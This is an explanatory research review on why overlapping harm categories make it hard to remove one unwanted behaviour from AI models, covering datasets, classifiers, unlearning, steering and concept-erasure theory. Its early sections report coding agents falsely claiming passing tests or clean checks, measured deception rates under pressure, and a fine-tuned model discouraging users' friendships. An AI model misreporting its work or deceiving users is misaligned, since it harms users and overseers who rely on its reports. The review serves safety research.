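# Why overlapping harm categories make it harder to remove one unwanted behavior from an AI model

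## Harm categories, targeted removal and the kinds of overlap

Targeted removal is the attempt to suppress one unwanted behavior of an AI model without changing its other behaviors. Developers often try it with large language models, the systems that produce text for chatbots and coding assistants. These models learn useful skills from enormous collections of text, but they also learn unwanted behaviors, such as producing insults, giving instructions for making weapons and making false statements about their own work. Developers sort these behaviors into harm categories, which are named classes of unwanted content or behavior, and may then work on one category at a time. Some categories seem to stand alone, but others overlap with behavior the model should keep, and researchers have long suspected that these are harder to remove.

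A chatbot might refuse requests for help with building weapons and, under a separate rule, requests for methods of self-harm. Real rulebooks are organized roughly this way. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, for example, has one heading for weapons and another that covers suicide and self-harm along with eating disorders and harassment. In this example, a request usually falls under one rule, the model declines it, and there is no useful answer to preserve.

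Another assistant might fix a user's code and then falsely claim that all the tests pass. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports that coding agents (assistants that edit files and run commands on their own) had written for real users, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. Such claims can appear alongside genuine work. In one session, the agent merged the requested changes and passed 225 tests, but sent the result to the wrong place and reported "Done." In another, an agent cut a code checker's output down to a summary line and announced "All clean", though a later check found a formatting error.

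*DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines deception as misrepresentation in pursuit of a goal, and its tests give the agent the relevant facts, so ignorance cannot explain a false report. Across nine models, deception rates on coding tasks ranged from 2% to 22% under routine instructions and from 11% to 68% with an added inducement, such as pressure or a reward. A developer who wants to remove deception in this sense has a different target from one who wants to remove every inaccurate report, even though a deceptive report and a mistaken one can contain the same false sentence.

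### Disjoint, independent, co-occurring and nested categories

In everyday use, "separate" can describe several relations between categories that have distinct definitions in probability theory. In this section, P(A) is the share of examples that belong to category A, and P(A and B) is the share that belong to both A and B.

- Disjoint categories can never share an example, so P(A and B) = 0.
- Independent categories occur together exactly as often as chance predicts, so P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B).
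- Co-occurring categories occur together more often than that, so P(A and B) > P(A) × P(B).
- Nested categories sit one inside the other, as biological weapons sit inside weapons. If A is the inner category, P(A and B) = P(A).

Suppose that 200 of 10,000 requests concern weapons and 100 concern self-harm. If the categories were independent, we would expect two requests to concern both. If 40 do, the categories co-occur. If none do because the definitions don't allow a request to belong to both, the categories are disjoint. Disjoint categories that both occur can't be independent, because knowing that a request is about weapons rules out that it is about self-harm.

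The difference is easy to miss in data. With the counts above, disjoint categories have a correlation of about −0.014, which a reader of a correlation table would take for zero. A near-zero correlation between two rare categories is therefore weak evidence about which relation holds.

Categories with separate rules can still overlap. A person who asks how to get a gun in order to end their own life has asked about both weapons and self-harm. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a collection of questions and answers labeled for 14 kinds of harm, states that its categories are not mutually exclusive. A request for malware that steals personal data belongs under both malware and privacy violation, and Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, had to exclude such prompts to get sets that did not overlap. So the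 categories in the refusal example are only roughly disjoint, unless someone removes the prompts that fit more than one.

The boundaries between harm categories are also a choice. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) states that its filter's list of harms "encodes one deployment policy" and advises operators with another policy to relabel the data. *SingGuard* (2026) describes a filter with a nested list of harms that lets operators change the active rules by product or region. An operator who merges or splits categories changes how much the labels overlap without changing the underlying model.

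### Labels, answers and internal representations

Overlap can lie in three places, and a finding about one of them does not carry over automatically to the others.

Label overlap means that one example has two category labels. This overlap depends on both the examples and the labeling scheme, as the relabeling case shows.

Overlap can also occur within the wording of a single answer. In the coding example, the false sentence about the tests stands next to the repaired code, so an editor could delete the sentence and keep the repair. Ji and colleagues give a harder case, in which a user asks how to make methamphetamine and gets accurate, step-by-step instructions. They count the answer as helpful, because it is thorough, and as extremely harmful. No editor could remove the harmful content and keep the helpful content, because both consist of the same steps.

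The last place categories can overlap is inside the model. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and at each layer it represents every token (a word or piece of a word) as a long list of numbers called activations. These numbers are the coordinates of a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. A direction is a vector in this space along which some concept or behavior varies. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, find a direction by the standard method of contrasting activations from prompts that express a behavior with activations from prompts that suppress it. Representational overlap means that two categories use the same internal structure, either a direction or a set of weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Many papers call this entanglement. Some of it may be unavoidable, because a network can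 store more features than it has dimensions, which forces features to partly share directions. This is called superposition.

Harm categories with separate labels can still overlap inside a model. Orgad and colleagues located the weights that a model relied on to produce one kind of harmful answer, such as malware, and set those weights, a tiny fraction of the total, to zero. The model also produced less hate speech and fewer instructions for physical harm, even though the researchers had kept the tested category out of the data they used to choose the weights. The amount of overlap depends on the model. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) reports that one image generator's text encoder, the component that turns a prompt into numbers, placed nine of ten concepts in overlapping regions, while another generator's encoder showed no measurable overlap for any of the five concepts tested.

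Training can even link two behaviors that have no natural connection. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, trained models on documents about an invented character that explains science like a playful rubber duck and also discourages human friendships. After training on the documents alone, the models did not discourage friendships. They began urging users to let their friendships drift after further training on answers that showed only the rubber-duck style and never mentioned friendship.

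### Harm that overlaps with harm, and harm that overlaps with help

Overlap between harms is no obstacle for a developer who wants to remove all of the overlapping harms, and it may help. When Orgad and colleagues removed weights to target one category of harm, the model also gave fewer harmful answers in other categories.

Overlap becomes a problem when a deployment has to treat the categories differently, which is common. Anthropic's verification programs for cybersecurity and the life sciences let approved users get adjusted safeguards. A security firm in such a program may need the model to discuss attack code but still refuse to write hate speech. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, has some rules that nobody can override and others that may vary with the product or the user's age. If two categories share a mechanism inside the model,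 loosening restrictions on one may loosen them on the other, and suppressing one for a particular customer may needlessly suppress the other.

Overlap between harmful and helpful behavior is a problem in every deployment, because developers always want to keep the helpful behavior. In the coding example, the user wants working code, so a model that stopped making false claims about tests by no longer fixing code, or by no longer reporting on its work, would not be doing its job. The refusal example has the same problem to some extent, because a chatbot that has learned to avoid the whole subject of self-harm will fail a worried parent who asks about warning signs.

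### Ways to remove a behavior

Removal methods act at different stages of a model's life cycle and on units of different sizes, from a whole document to a single activation. The size of the unit largely determines what else a method removes along with the target.

Filtering happens earliest, before the model is trained. The developer deletes documents that contain the unwanted material, which also removes everything else in those documents. Filtering after a model has been trained means retraining it from scratch, which is very expensive for a large model. Retraining is still the standard for judging cheaper methods. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of those methods, defines the ideal result as the model that developers would have got by retraining without the data in question.

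Refusing and blocking apply to whole requests or whole answers. Either the model learns to decline, or a separate filter checks its inputs and outputs. Ji and colleagues judge the question and answer as a pair rather than the question alone, arguing that a harmful question can receive a safe and useful answer. This unit is about right for the refusal example but too coarse for the coding example, where a filter that blocks the answer discards the repair along with the false sentence. The system could generate new answers until one passes, but this takes time and works only if the model sometimes reports honestly.

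Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as coding answers with accurate reports. It adjusts weights that the model also uses elsewhere, so its effects can spread beyond the examples. It can also leave the mechanisms behind an unwanted behavior in place. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) describes earlier work on direct preference optimization, a form of fine-tuning on pairs of better and worse answers. In that work, the training left the internal vectors that promote toxic language largely intact, and the model learned to bypass them.

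Unlearning changes a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge or behavior without retraining from scratch. The developer supplies a forget set, the examples whose effect should go, and usually a retain set, the examples whose effect should stay. A typical method then minimizes a combined loss

L = L_forget + λ · L_retain

Here L_forget falls as the model gets worse at the forget set, L_retain falls as it gets better at the retain set, and λ sets the weight of the retain term. In the simplest version, gradient ascent, the forget term is the ordinary training loss with its sign reversed. Ren and colleagues report that gradient ascent alone can badly damage a model's general abilities, which is why researchers added the retain term. They also review evidence that many methods meant to erase knowledge only keep it out of the output, which is all that a separate group of methods is meant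 to do.

In the coding example, the developer has to decide what to put in the forget set. If the whole answer goes in, unlearning trains the model against the repair as well as the false claim. Some methods try to avoid this by selecting particular passages or tokens to forget. This helps when the false claim is separate from the good code, but it doesn't help with the drug recipe.

Steering leaves the weights alone and changes the activations while the model runs. In the notation of Ong and colleagues, the activation h at a chosen layer becomes

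h′ = h + α · n · v

where v is the direction for the behavior, n is a scaling factor that makes strengths comparable across layers, and α sets the strength. A positive α pushes toward the behavior and a negative one away from it. Their version applies the change at every token of the prompt and the answer. A developer who steered the coding assistant away from false claims in this way would also be pushing on its activations while it wrote the code. Finer tools exist. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to split activations into many features, few of them active at once, so that a developer can turn down a single feature. Pruning, the method of Orgad and colleagues, sets selected weights to zero.

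### What "harder" means

A removal can go wrong in two ways. Collateral damage is unintended change to behavior or knowledge that was meant to stay. Leakage is the part of the target behavior that survives and shows up under other prompts. Reducing one often increases the other. For example, *You Can't Have It Both Ways* describes erasure methods that suppressed leakage in image generators but visibly spoiled pictures of related things, such as donkeys and zebras.

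The damage from a removal is a poor measure of its difficulty unless we also know how much of the unwanted behavior was removed. Suppose one developer cuts false test reports from 30 in 100 answers to 3, and the assistant's success at fixing bugs falls by one percentage point. Another developer makes the same cut in a different behavior, and success falls by six points. The second removal was harder. It would still have been harder if the second developer had stopped at one point of damage and left 15 bad answers in 100. But if we know only that success fell by one point in one case and six in the other, we can't tell which removal was harder, because the one that did less damage may have removed almost none of the behavior.

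One removal is harder than another if it causes more collateral damage at the same strength of removal, or leaves more leakage at the same damage. Researchers often plot this trade-off as a frontier, a curve through the best combinations of removal and preservation that a set of methods can reach. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) compare models at a fixed level of forgetting. Orgad and colleagues treat separability as a property of the whole curve rather than a single point.

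Other researchers combine forgetting and damage to the rest of the model into one score. In *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024) measure the gap in accuracy between the unlearned model and a model retrained without the forget set. They measure it on the forget set, the retain set and fresh test data, subtract each gap from 1 and multiply the results, so a perfect match scores 1. The score is useful for ranking, but a score of 0.8 can mean either poor forgetting with no damage or good forgetting with a lot of damage.

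The claim under test is that a behavior which co-occurs with other behaviors is harder to remove, in this sense, than a behavior in a disjoint category. This holds only if co-occurrence in labels or answers produces representational overlap, and that overlap makes the trade-off worse. On the second point, Zhao and colleagues hypothesize that if the model represents the forget set and the retain set similarly, trying to erase one will accidentally erase part of the other.

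Several findings would count against the claim that overlap makes removal harder. One is that removing co-occurring behaviors causes no more collateral damage than removing disjoint ones at the same strength. Another is that removing one of two disjoint categories regularly damages the other, which would make the labels a poor guide to difficulty. A third is that reducing the overlap inside a model, with the data and the removal method unchanged, does not improve the trade-off between removal and collateral damage. Researchers would have to measure the overlap before the removal, because inferring it from the difficulty of removal would make the claim true by definition. The choice of measure also matters. Ong and colleagues found that similarity between two steering directions poorly predicted how far steering one behavior would change the other.

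Comparing the refusal example with the coding example would reveal little about the effect of overlap, because the two differ in other ways as well. Responses to weapons requests depend largely on what the model knows, while false reports depend largely on what it tends to do. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* treats removing dangerous knowledge and removing toxic language as different problems for much the same reason. Zhao and colleagues found that how thoroughly a model has memorized the material also matters. The most informative experiments hold such differences fixed and vary only the overlap.

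## How often harm categories overlap in safety datasets and classifiers

Label overlap is the easiest kind of overlap to measure, because it only requires counting the examples in a labeled dataset that carry two labels. But some labeling schemes allow only one label per example, and so do some classifiers, the programs that developers train to sort text into categories.

### Single-label and multi-label classifiers

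A classifier reads a text and computes a raw score s for each category. A single-label classifier usually turns these scores into probabilities with the softmax function,

p_i = exp(s_i) / (exp(s_1) + … + exp(s_M))

where M is the number of categories. The probabilities sum to one, and the classifier returns the category with the largest. A multi-label classifier applies the sigmoid function to each score separately,

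p_i = 1 / (1 + exp(−s_i))

and returns every category whose probability passes a threshold, often 0.5. In effect it answers a separate yes-or-no question for each category.

Suppose an answer insults an ethnic group and also threatens to hurt its members. A classifier with the categories hate, threat and harmless gives it scores of 3, 3 and 0. With softmax, hate and threat each get a probability of 0.49, and the classifier has to drop one more or less arbitrarily. If the threat were more explicit and its score rose to 4, the probability of hate would fall to 0.27, even though the answer would be just as hateful. With a sigmoid, the probability of hate is 0.95 in both cases, and the classifier returns both labels.

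Softmax is the right choice for disjoint categories. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) describes a small safety filter that uses softmax to decide whether a text is safe or unsafe, and sigmoids to pick out any of 14 harm categories and 11 jailbreak strategies (ways of tricking a model into breaking its rules). One drawback of scoring labels separately is that the classifier can return labels that contradict each other. GLiGuard's harm labels include "benign", so the filter could mark an answer as both benign and violent. In such cases, a fixed rule makes the text unsafe if it has any harm label other than benign.

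Scoring each harm category separately doesn't make the categories statistically independent. If hate and threats often occur together in the training data, a good multi-label classifier will often give both labels to the same text. Separate scoring allows for overlap but doesn't show how much there is.

### From correlation to deleted answers

Researchers often report overlap as a correlation between two labels. For yes-or-no labels, this is

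r = (P(A and B) − P(A) × P(B)) / √(P(A) × (1 − P(A)) × P(B) × (1 − P(B)))

Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 answers, of which 200 belong to category A and 200 to category B. If a developer deletes every A answer before training a model, how many B answers are lost depends on how many belong to both categories.

| Answers in both A and B | Correlation | Share of B deleted | B's share of what remains |
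|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.25 | 0% | 25% |
| 40 | 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 100 | 0.375 | 50% | 12.5% |

In the middle row, where the correlation is zero, deleting A still removes a fifth of B, because A makes up a fifth of the data and B is independent of it. The dataset gets smaller, but B is as common in it as before. When the categories are positively correlated, the deletion also makes B rarer in the remaining data. The developer may welcome this if B is another harm, but if B is something like accurate medical information, the deletion removes half of it for reasons unrelated to its quality.

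The correlation between two categories is also the same in both directions, but deleting A can remove a different share of B than deleting B removes of A. Suppose A has only 50 answers, all of which are also in B, which still has 200. The correlation is 0.46, not much higher than in the last row of the table. Deleting A removes a quarter of B, but deleting B removes all of A. A developer therefore needs the counts as well as the correlation to predict how much of one category will be lost when the other is deleted.

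### Measured overlap

In the 2023 BeaverTails dataset, Ji and colleagues report a correlation of 0.408 between two of the 14 categories, "discrimination, stereotype, injustice" and "hate speech, offensive language". At this correlation, if each category covered 20% of the answers, as in the example above, about 105 of the 200 answers in one would also be in the other. If each covered 10%, about 47% of the answers in one would also be in the other.

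Category names can be a poor guide to overlap. Ji and colleagues also found a notable correlation between violence and "non-violent unethical behavior", which sound like separate categories. They explain that their violence category includes incitement and detailed instructions for crimes, neither of which requires physical force. Animal abuse showed no correlation with misinformation about ethics, laws and safety. Ji and colleagues suggest that this may be because both are uncommon in the data. If so, the lack of correlation is weak evidence about how the two subjects are related.

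The prompts behind these figures came mostly from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to provoke harmful output. The answers in the first release came from Alpaca-7B, a small model that did poorly on the paper's safety evaluation. More than half of the question-and-answer pairs were unsafe. Ordinary conversations with a current chatbot would contain far less harm, and possibly a different mix of harms.

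A newer dataset, RabakBench, shows a similar pattern. *Lost in Localization* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a test set of 1,341 texts in Singlish, the English-based creole of Singapore, with translations into Chinese, Malay and Tamil. It has six harm categories, and a text can belong to several or none. In the co-occurrence counts, physical violence and the more severe level of hate overlap most, almost by definition, because the severe level covers calls for harm against a protected group. The broad category "all other misconduct" overlaps moderately with insults, explicit sexual content and violence, while self-harm and the milder level of hate overlap least with the rest. Chua and colleagues conclude that their categories are "largely independent and separable".

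In both RabakBench and BeaverTails, overlap is concentrated in a few pairs of categories, and much of it follows from the category definitions. A developer who wants to know whether two particular harms overlap would learn little from an average over all pairs.

Both datasets mainly count overlap between one harm and another. Neither has a label for harm that overlaps with help, as when a coding assistant repairs a program and then lies about the tests. A closer analogue comes from image data. In *ShieldCLIP*, Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite harmless captions around harmful concepts, generated images from the new captions, and labeled each caption and image separately. Both were unsafe in 52.3% of pairs, only the caption in 30.5%, only the image in 8.4%, and neither in 8.8%. These shares imply a correlation of only about 0.11 between an unsafe caption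 and an unsafe image, even though each image was made from its caption. A caption about fraud, for instance, may produce a picture of an ordinary office.

Earlier work by some of the same researchers had treated both the caption and the image in every generated pair as unsafe. On the new data, that rule would have given 47.7% of the pairs at least one wrong label, and training would have pushed the model away from harmless captions and images. With separate labels, ShieldCLIP changes only the model's representation of the unsafe part. A text answer is rarely as easy to divide, but a single label for the whole answer similarly doesn't identify any harmless material in it.

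### How labeling schemes create and hide overlap

Whether an answer counts as belonging to more than one harm category can depend on the labeling scheme. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeAtlas-VL*, describe a dataset of 1.5 million images, requests and answers in which every example that isn't clearly safe gets exactly one of 15 harm categories. To sort the images, they compared each one with thousands of short descriptions of harmful scenes and kept only the category of the best match. Two AI models then labeled each image independently, and the researchers discarded conflicting judgments. An image that shows both drug use and self-harm seems especially likely to get different labels from the two models, so this step may have removed overlapping cases along with mistakes.

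Labels that assign each example exactly one category can't show how often categories co-occur. With 15 equally common categories, the correlation between any two is −0.07, whatever the examples contain.

OpenAI's moderation labels instead nest some categories inside others. In the definitions that Egal and Taskin (2026) reproduce in *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says*, "hate/threatening" covers content in the "hate" category that also includes violence or serious harm toward the group. The harassment labels have the same structure. The hateful and threatening answer from the earlier example therefore has a label of its own. To compare filters, Chua and colleagues matched "hate/threatening" to two of their own labels, severe hate and physical violence. The same answer thus has one specific label under OpenAI's scheme but counts as a case of co-occurrence under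 RabakBench's.

RabakBench also has labels that are disjoint only because of an annotation rule. When a text meets the definitions of both levels of hate, annotators must choose the more severe one. As a result, no text in the data has both labels, even though a call to attack a group can easily include the stereotypes that define the milder level.

*Opir* (Stepanov and Smechov, 2026) goes furthest toward allowing overlap. Its filters use 16 broad categories, 126 narrower ones and 854 specific labels, each of which belongs to a broader category. The larger filters can return several categories for one text. The specific labels let an operator target a narrow behavior, such as malicious instructions hidden in a calendar event, without targeting all of AI system security, but they also create many more boundaries on which annotators and classifiers can disagree.

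Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025), in *AEGIS2.0*, describe a dataset of 34,248 examples with 12 core harm categories and 9 finer ones, where each example can have several categories. To measure how well their filter names the kind of harm, they group related categories into broader themes and count a prediction as correct if it falls in the same theme as the human label. They do this because profane or disturbing content may also qualify as hate speech or violence. By this measure, the filter's accuracy reaches 94%. The measure suits an operator who wants to tell users roughly why a request was blocked, but the result isn't evidence that the filter can tell overlapping categories apart, because a prediction that confuses two categories within a theme still counts as correct.

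### Disagreement among annotators

Overlap counts also reflect disagreements among the people or models that assign the labels. In the larger release of BeaverTails, crowdworkers agreed on 81.68% of safe-or-unsafe labels. About 55% of the labels were unsafe, so two people labeling at random at that rate would agree about half the time. Correcting for this gives a Cohen's kappa of roughly 0.63, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Both figures measure agreement only on whether an answer is harmful. Two annotators could agree that an answer is unsafe while one calls it hate speech and the other calls it discrimination.

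The other datasets report similar levels of agreement on somewhat different tasks. Ghosh and colleagues report about 74% agreement among annotators who judged whole conversations. Chua and colleagues compared three language models with the consensus of human experts and found kappas of 0.68 to 0.72, but on a sample of only 50 texts. Wang and colleagues instead used disagreement to grade safety. They ran three existing safety filters on each request and answer and grouped the 12 possible combinations of verdicts into five levels, from clearly safe to clearly unsafe. These levels reflect doubt about whether something is harmful, not about which kind of harm it is.

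The way researchers combine conflicting labels can change how much overlap they measure. Suppose three judges all call an answer unsafe, but two label it a threat and the third labels it hate. Chua and colleagues take a majority vote on each category, which would leave only the threat label. For answers in their dataset, Ghosh and colleagues take a majority vote on safety but keep every category that any judge named, which would produce both labels. The second rule can make an answer appear to belong to two categories when the judges only disagreed about which one applied.

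Missing labels have the opposite effect and make the overlap look smaller than it is. In the last row of the table, 100 answers belong to both A and B. If annotators missed one label in five at random, they would record 160 answers in each category and about 64 in both, and the measured correlation would fall from 0.375 to about 0.29. A developer who deleted every answer labeled A would also leave 40 A answers in the data, and the remaining target behavior could later show up as leakage.

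### Whether several labels make classification harder

If classifiers made more mistakes on answers that belong to several categories, overlap would make it harder for a developer to find the unwanted behavior, which is the first step in removing it. The published scores don't show whether they do. Zaratiana and colleagues report their main results for the decision between safe and unsafe. The merged scoring in AEGIS2.0 doesn't show when a classifier confuses related categories. Stepanov and Smechov compare four filters on category labels, but they give one accuracy for each of 17 dataset splits, which combines answers with one label and answers with several.

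The Opir filters' results suggest that identifying the type of harm in a text is harder than detecting that the text is harmful. The largest filter averaged 54% on the category splits. On 12 safe-or-unsafe tasks, its average F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, was 0.80. The two measures aren't directly comparable, and choosing among many labels is harder than choosing between two even if every text has only one correct label. The same filter reached 91% on the categories of SimpleSafetyTests, a small set of unambiguous prompts, and 41% on those of BeaverTails. The two datasets also differ in their texts and lists of categories, so the lower score on BeaverTails may not be due to its overlapping categories.

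A comparison within one dataset could still mislead. If a classifier gets each label right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets both labels right on 81% of two-label answers. Its accuracy on complete sets of labels would drop even though overlap had not made it less accurate on any single label. Overlap may help a filter that blocks anything with at least one harm label. If the filter catches each kind of harm 80% of the time, again with independent errors, it would catch 96% of answers containing two kinds. A fairer test would compare how often the same classifier detects one category, such as hate, in answers that are only hateful and in equally hateful answers that also contain a threat.

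Even a perfect classifier would show only which categories apply to a text, not whether the model that wrote it uses the same internal structure for those categories. GLiGuard illustrates this gap because it gives each category a separate probability but computes all of them with one shared network. Similarly, Orgad and colleagues found shared weights behind harm categories that had no prompts in common. A developer can use correlations between labels to work out how much of category B disappears from a dataset along with category A, but not how a model represents either category.

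## Mathematical limits on removing one of two overlapping concepts

Suppose a model represents deception and technical help as two directions in its activations, and a developer uses a simple edit to delete the deception direction. If the two directions are at right angles, the edit leaves technical help intact. If they aren't, which is common in networks that store more features than they have dimensions, the edit also deletes part of technical help. Researchers have proved when a developer can avoid this loss, and the trade-off involved is easy to calculate.

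### When a linear classifier can no longer read a concept

A linear classifier multiplies each number in an activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. By one simple standard, a concept has been removed when no linear classifier can use the activations to predict it. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that an edit meets this standard exactly when every class has the same average activation afterward. For a yes-or-no concept such as deception, the average activation over deceptive answers must equal the average over honest ones.

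The losses that developers normally use to train classifiers are convex, which means that the loss on an average prediction is never higher than the average loss on the separate predictions. Replacing every activation with the average of its class therefore can't raise a linear classifier's loss. If all classes have the same average, the classifier then receives the same input for every example, so it can't do better than a constant guess. Conversely, if the averages differ, shifting the weights slightly in the direction of the difference gives a lower loss than the best constant guess.

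A concept can remain detectable even when its classes have equal averages. Suppose that along one axis, half of the honest answers lie at −1 and half at +1, while all the deceptive answers lie at 0. Both averages are 0, so a trained linear classifier makes the same guess for every answer, but squaring the values separates the classes perfectly. If the classes are equally common, even a threshold set by hand at 0.5 classifies three-quarters of the answers correctly. This is possible because the theorem covers convex training losses, not accuracy.

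A developer can make the two class averages equal by multiplying each activation by a matrix P that satisfies Pd = 0, where d is the difference between the averages. Erasing a yes-or-no concept therefore requires removing only one dimension, but the condition doesn't determine how P changes the other directions. LEACE, which Belrose and colleagues derived from this result, uses the edit that changes the activations least on average. It first rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction (whitening), then deletes the unwanted direction and undoes the rescaling.

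The choice of removal method matters a great deal in a model that the developer doesn't retrain. Belrose and colleagues removed information about parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from every layer of the language model LLaMA 7B. Its error in predicting text rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE, and to 3.24 with SAL, an older method that also equalizes the averages but ignores correlations between features. Deleting the same number of random directions had no visible effect. Some of the rise under LEACE presumably reflects how much the model relies on grammar. The extra rise under SAL seems to be damage to other information, since both methods meet the same standard of removal.

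### Keeping a second concept

LEACE keeps its edit small but takes no account of which other concepts the developer wants to keep. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, add that information. Their method, SPLICE, uses one label z for the unwanted concept and another label y for the wanted one. It requires

PΣ_xz = 0 and PΣ_xy = Σ_xy

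where Σ_xz is the covariance between the activations and the unwanted label, and Σ_xy is the covariance with the wanted one. For a yes-or-no label, this covariance is a single direction, parallel to the difference between the class averages. The first constraint hides the unwanted concept from linear classifiers, and the second leaves the wanted concept's covariance exactly as it was.

Both constraints can hold if, after whitening, the subspaces spanned by the two covariances share only the zero vector. If they shared any other vector, P would have to send it both to zero and to itself. Whitening changes angles but can't merge two different directions, so for two yes-or-no concepts the condition fails only when their directions lie on the same line. The edit is therefore still possible when the concepts partially overlap, but it has to change the model's representations more.

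A two-dimensional example shows the tradeoff. Let the unwanted and wanted directions be the unit vectors (1, 0) and (cos θ, sin θ), where θ is the angle between them. An orthogonal projection that removes the unwanted direction sets the first coordinate to zero, which shortens the wanted direction to (0, sin θ), a vector of length sin θ. A projection that removes the unwanted direction but leaves the wanted direction unchanged must send each point (a, b) to (b cos θ / sin θ, b). It stretches (0, 1) to a length of 1/sin θ, which is the projection's norm, the largest factor by which it stretches any vector.

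| Cosine of the angle | Wanted direction's length after orthogonal projection | Norm of the projection that keeps it whole |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.4 | 0.92 | 1.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.44 | 2.29 |
| 0.99 | 0.14 | 7.09 |

Either projection does little harm at a cosine of 0.4, but at 0.9 the developer must either lose more than half of the wanted direction's length or stretch something else to more than twice its size. What is stretched could be noise or a third concept that nobody thought to protect. The calculation covers only how activations move. A model's behavior may change by more or less than one would expect from the angle, as Ong and colleagues found for steering.

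### How co-occurring labels pull the directions together

A developer has to estimate the directions for both concepts from labeled examples. If the two labels often appear on the same examples, the estimated directions tilt toward each other, even when the model represents the concepts at right angles.

Suppose each activation has two coordinates, g for gender and p for profession, each equal to +1 or −1. Both values are equally common, and the coordinates agree in 90% of the examples, so their correlation is 0.8. The examples with g = +1 then have an average p of 0.8, so the estimated gender direction is parallel to (1, 0.8). Likewise, the estimated profession direction is parallel to (0.8, 1). The cosine between these directions is 0.98 before whitening and 0.8 after it, although the underlying coordinates are at right angles. Erasing gender with LEACE would reduce each activation to the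 single number p − 0.8g, and only 8% of the squared covariance with profession would remain.

Holstege and colleagues found a very similar figure in a real network. They trained BERT, an older language model, to recognize professors from short biographies, and varied how often the labels "professor" and "male" occurred together in the data. When the two labels agreed in 90% of the biographies, LEACE left 7% of the squared covariance with the profession label and SAL left 0.1%. SPLICE left all of it, as its design guarantees. They then fitted a new classifier to the edited activations and tested it on biographies in which profession and gender were unrelated. SPLICE's advantage in accuracy grew as the two labels co-occurred more often in the training data. They found the same pattern when they removed information about a comment's language and kept information about its toxicity.

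These experiments support the claim that co-occurrence makes linear removal harder, but they don't show that the network stored the two concepts together. The match with the simple example suggests that much of the loss could come from the data used to find the directions. The researchers also trained BERT on the same co-occurring labels, which could have tilted the directions inside the network too. In the simple example, a developer could avoid the problem by estimating the gender direction from examples in which gender and profession are unrelated. The estimate would be (1, 0), and removing that direction would leave p unchanged.

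Preserving a covariance doesn't guarantee that behavior stays the same. Holstege and colleagues gave Llama models sentences about professions, such as "the plumber wanted that", and measured how two scores for each profession affected the odds that the model would continue with "he" rather than "she". One was a stereotype score (high for plumber, low for nurse) and the other a factual score (high for waiter, low for waitress). In Llama 2 7B, a one-unit rise in the stereotype score originally multiplied the odds of "he" by 3.6. SAL, LEACE and SPLICE all brought this factor to between 0.79 and 0.85, where 1 would mean no effect. The factor for the factual score, which the developer would want to keep unchanged, started at 15.7. It fell to 5.9 with SAL and 12.1 with LEACE, but rose to 24.3 with SPLICE, and to 78.2, about five times its original value, when the researchers applied SPLICE to the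 last nine layers.

### Why retraining can make the choice of projection irrelevant

Holstege and colleagues' second theorem limits what a better projection can achieve. Suppose two projections delete the same directions but treat the remaining ones differently. A reversible linear map then turns the output of one into the output of the other, so both keep the same information. A linear classifier trained from scratch on either output can absorb this map into its weights and will make the same predictions. The theorem assumes that the training loss has a unique minimum and that training doesn't penalize large weights.

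In the gender example, LEACE and SPLICE both keep p − 0.8g, but SPLICE makes it about 3.6 times as large and points it in a different direction. When gender and profession agree, as they do in 90% of cases, this quantity is only ±0.2, while p is ±1. A little noise could hide a signal that small, and SPLICE would amplify noise in p − 0.8g by the same factor as the signal. For a retrained classifier, the damage depends on which directions the developer deletes, so a better projection that deletes the same directions can't repair it.

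Many classifiers do train with a penalty on large weights, known as regularization. A shrunken signal needs large weights to have any effect, so the penalty makes the classifier rely on it less. SPLICE helps in this case because its magnified copy of the signal needs smaller weights. When Holstege and colleagues reduced the penalty almost to zero, the differences between the methods disappeared, as the theorem predicts. The methods also performed alike after retraining on the full set of 28 professions, possibly because profession is less closely tied to gender there.

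Retraining can also bring back part of what the developer wanted to remove. After deleting gender from BERT's activations, Belrose and colleagues measured the gap between women and men in how often a classifier recognized their actual professions. The gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084, and overall accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. Retraining the classifier raised accuracy to 78.1% but widened the gap to 0.158. Retraining a large language model is often too expensive, so the choice of projection still matters for such models.

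### Limits on nonlinear removal

Language models are nonlinear, so they can use information that no linear classifier can detect. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that it is intractable to hide a concept from every nonlinear classifier without damaging the rest of the activation, unless the developer knows in detail how the data were generated.

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives a limit on how much information can survive the complete removal of a concept, even with unlimited computing power. If the edited representation Z contains no information about the concept A, the information it keeps about the original representation X is at most H(X|A), the uncertainty about X that remains once A is known. With four equally likely representations, two for each class of A, X holds two bits of information and Z can keep at most one. The result assumes a finite number of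 representations, each belonging to only one class. In the paper's experiments on synthetic data, LEACE left the concept recoverable, while two nonlinear methods hid it but lost much of the other information.

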